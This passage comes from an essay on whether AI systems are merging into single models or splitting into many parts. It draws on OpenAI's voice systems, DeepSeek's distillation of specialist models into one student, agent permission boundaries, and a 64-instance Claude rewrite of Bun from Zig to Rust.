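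Belcak and colleagues also consider the objection that a large model's broader understanding helps even with narrow tasks. They reply that fine-tuning can make a small model reliable enough, and that agent systems can divide complex problems into simple steps. But dividing a problem may lose information between steps. The savings on each step therefore have to outweigh the effects of any lost information, which comparing the models' prices doesn't measure.

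Experiments support mixing model sizes more than building a system entirely from very small models. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that teams of small models could outperform much larger single models on tool-heavy tasks, even when the large models had the same kind of access to tools. The coordinating model's capacity mattered most, and extra reasoning by its helpers improved results little or even made them worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that only models above a certain level of performance, usually larger ones, could run a multi-agent system effectively. A cheap model may therefore be good enough to extract an order number, but not to decide which agent should handle a difficult complaint.

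### Who may do what?

The coat shop keeps card numbers inside its payment service so that a mistake in the search page can't expose them. Much the same reason applies to AI. If only the claims agent may request a refund, an error by the letter-writing agent can't send money to the wrong customer. The payment service can enforce this rule without any change to the model. A mistake by a single agent with every permission would put more at risk.

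Separate contexts can also protect information. If the letter-writing agent never receives a customer's fraud file, it can't quote the file in a letter. Another agent might still carelessly pass it the same details, so the shop has to control messages as well as files. But if the shop fine-tuned its shared model on confidential fraud reports, it couldn't reliably restrict what the model learned to the fraud agent, so it would need a separate model or add-on for that agent.

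Ownership is harder to match to the parts of an AI system, because several groups may share responsibility for one decision. A refund may depend on the shop's policy, a supplier's model and another company's cloud service. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) proposes defining, at each boundary, who owns a part, what the part guarantees, how quickly it may change, and what evidence must cross the boundary. It separates business rules, control of the agents, the machines that run them, and company data. Under this proposal, it should be clear who may decide what even if one team builds all four. The four don't need separate teams or running programs, so ownership can be a reason for clear boundaries without being a reason for separate services.

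### What remains of the scale inference

The argument that a system should be split up as it grows is weakest for a model's weights, because developers don't have to divide them to make them understandable or to share work across a large team. Separate models are still worthwhile when a company handles enough routine requests to justify the cost of a small model, needs to retrain one component often, or has to keep confidential training data separate.

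The inference is stronger for contexts, where the limits are the model's rather than human ones. As those limits ease, developers may remove boundaries they needed a year earlier, and people could mistake this for another change in fashion.

The most lasting reasons to put boundaries between AI components are to control permissions and to let people check the work, and neither depends much on the system's size. A small help desk system that handles refunds and fraud files may need several boundaries from the start, while a much larger system that only translates public documents may need hardly any.

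## Has AI itself moved towards single models or towards many parts?

AI developers have merged and split many of their own systems since 2024, which provides a short record to compare with the predictions from software history. In the available cases, developers have mostly merged models that differed in subject or medium, so one model now does work that used to need several. They have often kept models separate when the models differed in speed or size. Even where weights have merged, running instances have multiplied, and some products run many copies of one model in different roles.

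### Three voice models, then one, then two

ChatGPT's original voice mode was a chain of three models. One turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. According to OpenAI, users waited 2.8 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o, announced in May 2024, takes in and produces audio itself, with an average response time of 320 milliseconds. Merging the three models probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since GPT-4o was also much faster than its predecessor on text alone.

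Merging also kept information that the chain lost. Uberti and Malkani (2026) write in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the chain ignored tone and pacing. A transcript of a customer saying "fine" doesn't show whether she is content or furious, and making the chain faster wouldn't recover that information.

OpenAI's earlier voice systems relied on a *turn detector*, a tiny model that estimated when the user had finished speaking. The large model could start only after the detector triggered. If it triggered too early, it cut the user off, and if it triggered too late, the reply felt slow. GPT-Live, OpenAI's third-generation voice system, has no turn detector in its audio path, and its voice model can listen and speak at the same time.

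GPT-Live also added a boundary that the previous version didn't have. When a question needs longer reasoning or a search, the voice model passes it to a separate, more capable model such as GPT-5.5 and keeps the conversation going while it waits. Results for another OpenAI speech model, GPT-Realtime-2, suggest why this helps. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that it scored 96.6% on a test of spoken reasoning at high effort and 71.8% at minimal effort, but took 2.33 seconds to produce audio at high effort and 1.12 seconds at minimal effort. Live conversation benefits from delays below half a second. A separate voice model can fill the silence that a single model would leave while it reasons.

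Some developers have kept the older kind of chain. *Agent in the middle*, one team's account of adding voice to its assistant, explains why the team decided against GPT-Live. The team would have had to rebuild the assistant's tools, memory and approval steps inside OpenAI's system. It also wanted *routing* (sending each request to a suitable model) and believed that GPT-Live couldn't pass hard questions to a stronger model. Uberti and Malkani's description contradicts that belief, but the team's wish to control its own tools is still a reason to keep the voice model separate from the rest of the assistant, however well the voice model works.

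Developers of self-driving cars could choose between many models and a single one. Baidu's Apollo, which had 18 learned models in 2020, was in use at about the same time as single networks that steer a car. These examples therefore don't show a move towards either design, and they are too old to show how driving systems work in 2026.

### Specialists that exist only during training

Several companies now train a group of specialist language models and then combine them into one model before release. They do this through *distillation*, which trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of one or more "teachers".

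The Chinese company DeepSeek has described this step in several releases. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company transferred reasoning ability from a specialised reasoning model to a general one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the company trained specialists in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search by agents, all from the same base model. The specialists then generated training examples for the final model. It performed only slightly worse than they did, and further reinforcement learning almost closed the gap. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using more than ten teacher models to train a single student.

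Other developers have adopted the same approach. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with seven specialist teachers, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one with twelve. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) applies the approach to models that create and edit images.

The specialists solve a problem that arises when developers train one model on everything at once, where improving one skill makes others worse. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, calls this the "see-saw" effect. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, add that separate specialists can train in parallel with different settings, and that a failed run affects only one of them. But they say developers ultimately want a single model that performs well in every field.

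In the method that Ma and colleagues recommend, *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own answer to a question. The specialist for that subject then gives the probability it would have assigned to each possible next token at every point in the answer. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, which for one token is

D = Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)].

Here p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the specialist's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. Suppose the student is equally likely to write "refund" or "repair", while the specialist would write "repair" 90% of the time. D is then about 0.51. If training raises the student's probability of "repair" to 80%, D falls to about 0.04. DeepSeek-V4's developers add up D across all the specialists, and can weight some more heavily than others.

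The specialists can be hard to recombine if they have changed a lot since they separated. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six specialists that had much more separate training than those in most earlier studies. The table shows how much of the specialists' improvement each method kept in the merged model.

| Method | Ma and colleagues, three fields | Liang and colleagues, six fields |
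|---|---|---|
| Average the models' weights | 33% | 24% |
| Add up each specialist's changes to the weights | 86% | 37% |
| Train on the specialists' written answers | 82% | 11% |
| Basic on-policy distillation | 94% | 30% |
| Liang and colleagues' full method | not tested | 97% |

The two columns come from different models and slightly different calculations, so extra separate training may not explain the whole contrast. Four of the six fields in the second column rely entirely on the company Kuaishou's unpublished internal tests, and a fifth relies on them in part. The 97% is less impressive than it sounds, because the specialists averaged only about 3.6 points better than the model they started from.

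Liang and colleagues' results also show the see-saw effect returning in the final round of training. The merged model's score rose from 76.8 to 78.9 in general reasoning, but fell from 81.7 to 80.9 in business understanding and from 69.7 to 68.8 in one specialised kind of reasoning.

These specialists are closer to what programmers call *branches*, temporary copies of a program's code that people change separately and then merge, than to services. Customers never send requests to the mathematics specialist, and the released model has no part that anyone could replace to improve its mathematics. The specialists do show that developers sometimes benefit from dividing training among separate projects, even when they intend to release one model.

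### A helper that had to read everything twice

DeepSeek-V4 also removed a separate model from a running product. Before a chatbot answers, software may need to decide whether to search the web, what to search for and what subject the question is about. Developers usually give these jobs to a small model, but it can't use the large model's stored calculations, so it has to process the whole conversation again to produce a few words.

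In DeepSeek-V4, the large model does these jobs itself. The software adds a special marker for each job to the end of the conversation, and the model produces the short answer by reusing calculations it has already done. DeepSeek says this shortens the wait for a reply and saves its engineers from maintaining another model, but gives no measurements. This case suggests that the savings from using small models for routine steps, described in the previous section, can disappear when the small model needs the same long context as the large one.

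DeepSeek has kept some models separate. It trained Speciale, an experimental version of V3.2, only on reasoning data and allowed it to reason for longer. V4 serves some of the same purpose by offering three levels of reasoning effort within one model, but it comes in two sizes, Flash with 284 billion weights and Pro with 1.6 trillion. Both cover the same range of subjects, so the choice between them depends on speed and price, much as GPT-Live separates quick conversation from slower reasoning.

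### Sixty-four instances and one program

The best-documented example of many running instances is a rewrite of Bun, a popular tool for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to another, Rust, in 11 days. He used a pre-release version of one model, Claude Fable 5, for much of the work.

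Sumner set up about 50 automated workflows, each for a task such as translating files or fixing failed tests. In a typical workflow, one instance wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth made the corrections. At the busiest times, 64 instances ran at once. The reviewers saw only the changed code and not the writer's reasoning, because Sumner thinks an instance tends to favour code it wrote. One reviewer noticed that some code would free the same memory twice, although it had compiled without errors and looked plausible.

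The instances shared a copy of the project and interfered with each other. Within about two minutes, one had set aside all uncommitted changes, another had restored them, and a command had then discarded work. Giving every instance its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner made four copies, put 16 instances on each, and banned the commands that had caused the trouble. The instances had separate contexts but could all change the same files, much like services that share a database, so they disrupted each other's work without any misleading handoff note.

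The job was unusually easy to divide. The old program had 1,448 source files, and each instance could translate one using the original and a common guide. Later, the Rust compiler produced a list of about 16,000 errors, which the workflows grouped by file and shared out. Bun also had a large set of tests written in a third language, so they could check both the old program and the new one. On Linux, the tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks.

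Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has since fixed. Most involved code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Two instances had reviewed every line and missed these errors. The writers and reviewers ran largely on the same model, so a shared blind spot may partly explain the misses, but only a comparison with different reviewers could establish that.

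By Sumner's own estimates, the job cost about $165,000 and would have taken three engineers a year. He didn't try it with a single agent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found signs that it used the unreleased version of Bun, as Sumner had said.

The rewrite combined all three kinds of structure. Up to 64 instances shared the work, most of which ran on one set of weights, and the result was one program. Sumner's team divided its code into about 100 separately compiled units so that it would build faster, but users still install and run it as a whole.

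### How far does the simple reading hold?

The cases agree with the simple reading for running instances. Sumner's 64 instances, Cursor's hundreds of agents and the subagents that Kimi K2.5's director creates all depend on running a model many times in different roles. But nobody has measured how common such products are. Most chatbot conversations may still involve one instance, and companies are more likely to write about an impressive group of agents than about a single agent that did the job.

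GPT-Live sometimes runs two copies of its voice model without splitting the work between them. When a long call is about to exceed the model's context, GPT-Live starts another instance with a shortened version of the conversation, runs both for a while, and then switches over. The caller still talks to one component, and the extra copy only prevents a pause.

A single set of weights increasingly handles both speech and text, or both mathematics and programming, but quick and slow work often uses separate models. A developer can combine these abilities without making every request slower, but a large model that reasons at length can't also reply in a fraction of a second. This reason for separate weights would weaken if large models became fast enough.

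The ordinary software around the models remains heavily divided, even at laboratories that release a single set of weights. GPT-Live carries audio on one path and runs tools and other application code on another, so a slow tool delays only its own result. Ma and colleagues ran each specialist teacher as a separate service during training. DeepSeek's system for giving agents safe places to run code has three main programs that call each other over a network, and one installation can manage hundreds of thousands of these places at once.

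The evidence has gaps that more examples of the same kind wouldn't fill. Almost all of it dates from 2024 to 2026, and most comes from the companies that built the systems. Much of what is known about merging specialist models comes from companies such as DeepSeek and Xiaomi that publish their models' weights. Other laboratories may also merge specialists, or they may do something quite different. Uberti and Malkani explain how audio moves through GPT-Live but not how large its voice model is or how OpenAI trained it. Outsiders generally can't tell how many models produce a hosted product's answers. Liang and colleagues note that even the companies that describe their merging methods offer little analysis of why their choices work.

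### What would each inference have predicted?

The number of models in OpenAI's voice systems went from three to one to two, which fits the alternation expected from the swing inference, but the latest version didn't bring back the earlier parts. Speech recognition and speech production stayed together, the turn detector disappeared, and the new split is between talking and longer thinking. Meanwhile DeepSeek was merging more specialists into its main model, so AI developers weren't all moving in the same direction. The cycle of training specialists and merging them again is more regular, but developers merge them as part of the original plan, not because splitting them turned out to be a mistake.

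The boundary-cost inference fits these cases best. Developers merged the voice models that had to exchange every sentence, the turn detector that held up every reply, and the small helper that had to reread every conversation. GPT-Live's new boundary falls where messages are less frequent and some delay is tolerable. OpenAI also starts the larger model's session and loads the conversation into it at the beginning of a call, so that less work remains when a hard question arrives. But the fit is partly hindsight, because nobody measured how heavily the parts of these systems interacted and then predicted which ones their developers would merge. A fairer test would make that prediction for a system that is still divided.

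The inference that AI will split into parts as it grows does not hold for the released weights. DeepSeek's largest model grew from 671 billion weights in V3.2 to 1.6 trillion in V4-Pro and remained one model. V4-Pro has 384 "experts" in each of its main layers, but DeepSeek trains and releases them together as a mixture of experts. The inference holds better during training, where the see-saw effect gives developers a reason to divide the work temporarily. It also fits the Bun rewrite, since half a million lines of code were too much for one context. Speed was another reason to use many instances there, and software history doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

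The Bun rewrite gives the replacement inference its strongest support. It replaced more than half a million lines of a program's code and used the same tests throughout. AI did the work, but the program was conventional software with unusually thorough tests. Replacing a learned component was more complicated for OpenAI. ChatGPT's message display and some of its safety and analytics software were designed for conversations made up of separate turns. GPT-Live's speech is continuous and can overlap, so engineers had to write software that infers turns from it. They also ran the new system silently on a growing share of real calls before users heard it, and found faults that short tests had missed.

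Merging specialist models makes them harder to replace individually. While they are separate, a team can retrain the programming model without affecting the mathematics model. After the merger, the team can still improve the programming specialist, but it has to distil it into the shared model and then check whether performance in other subjects has dropped. Laboratories have accepted this to release one model, which suggests that easy replacement matters less to them at the level of weights than it did to the software companies that split their programs into services.
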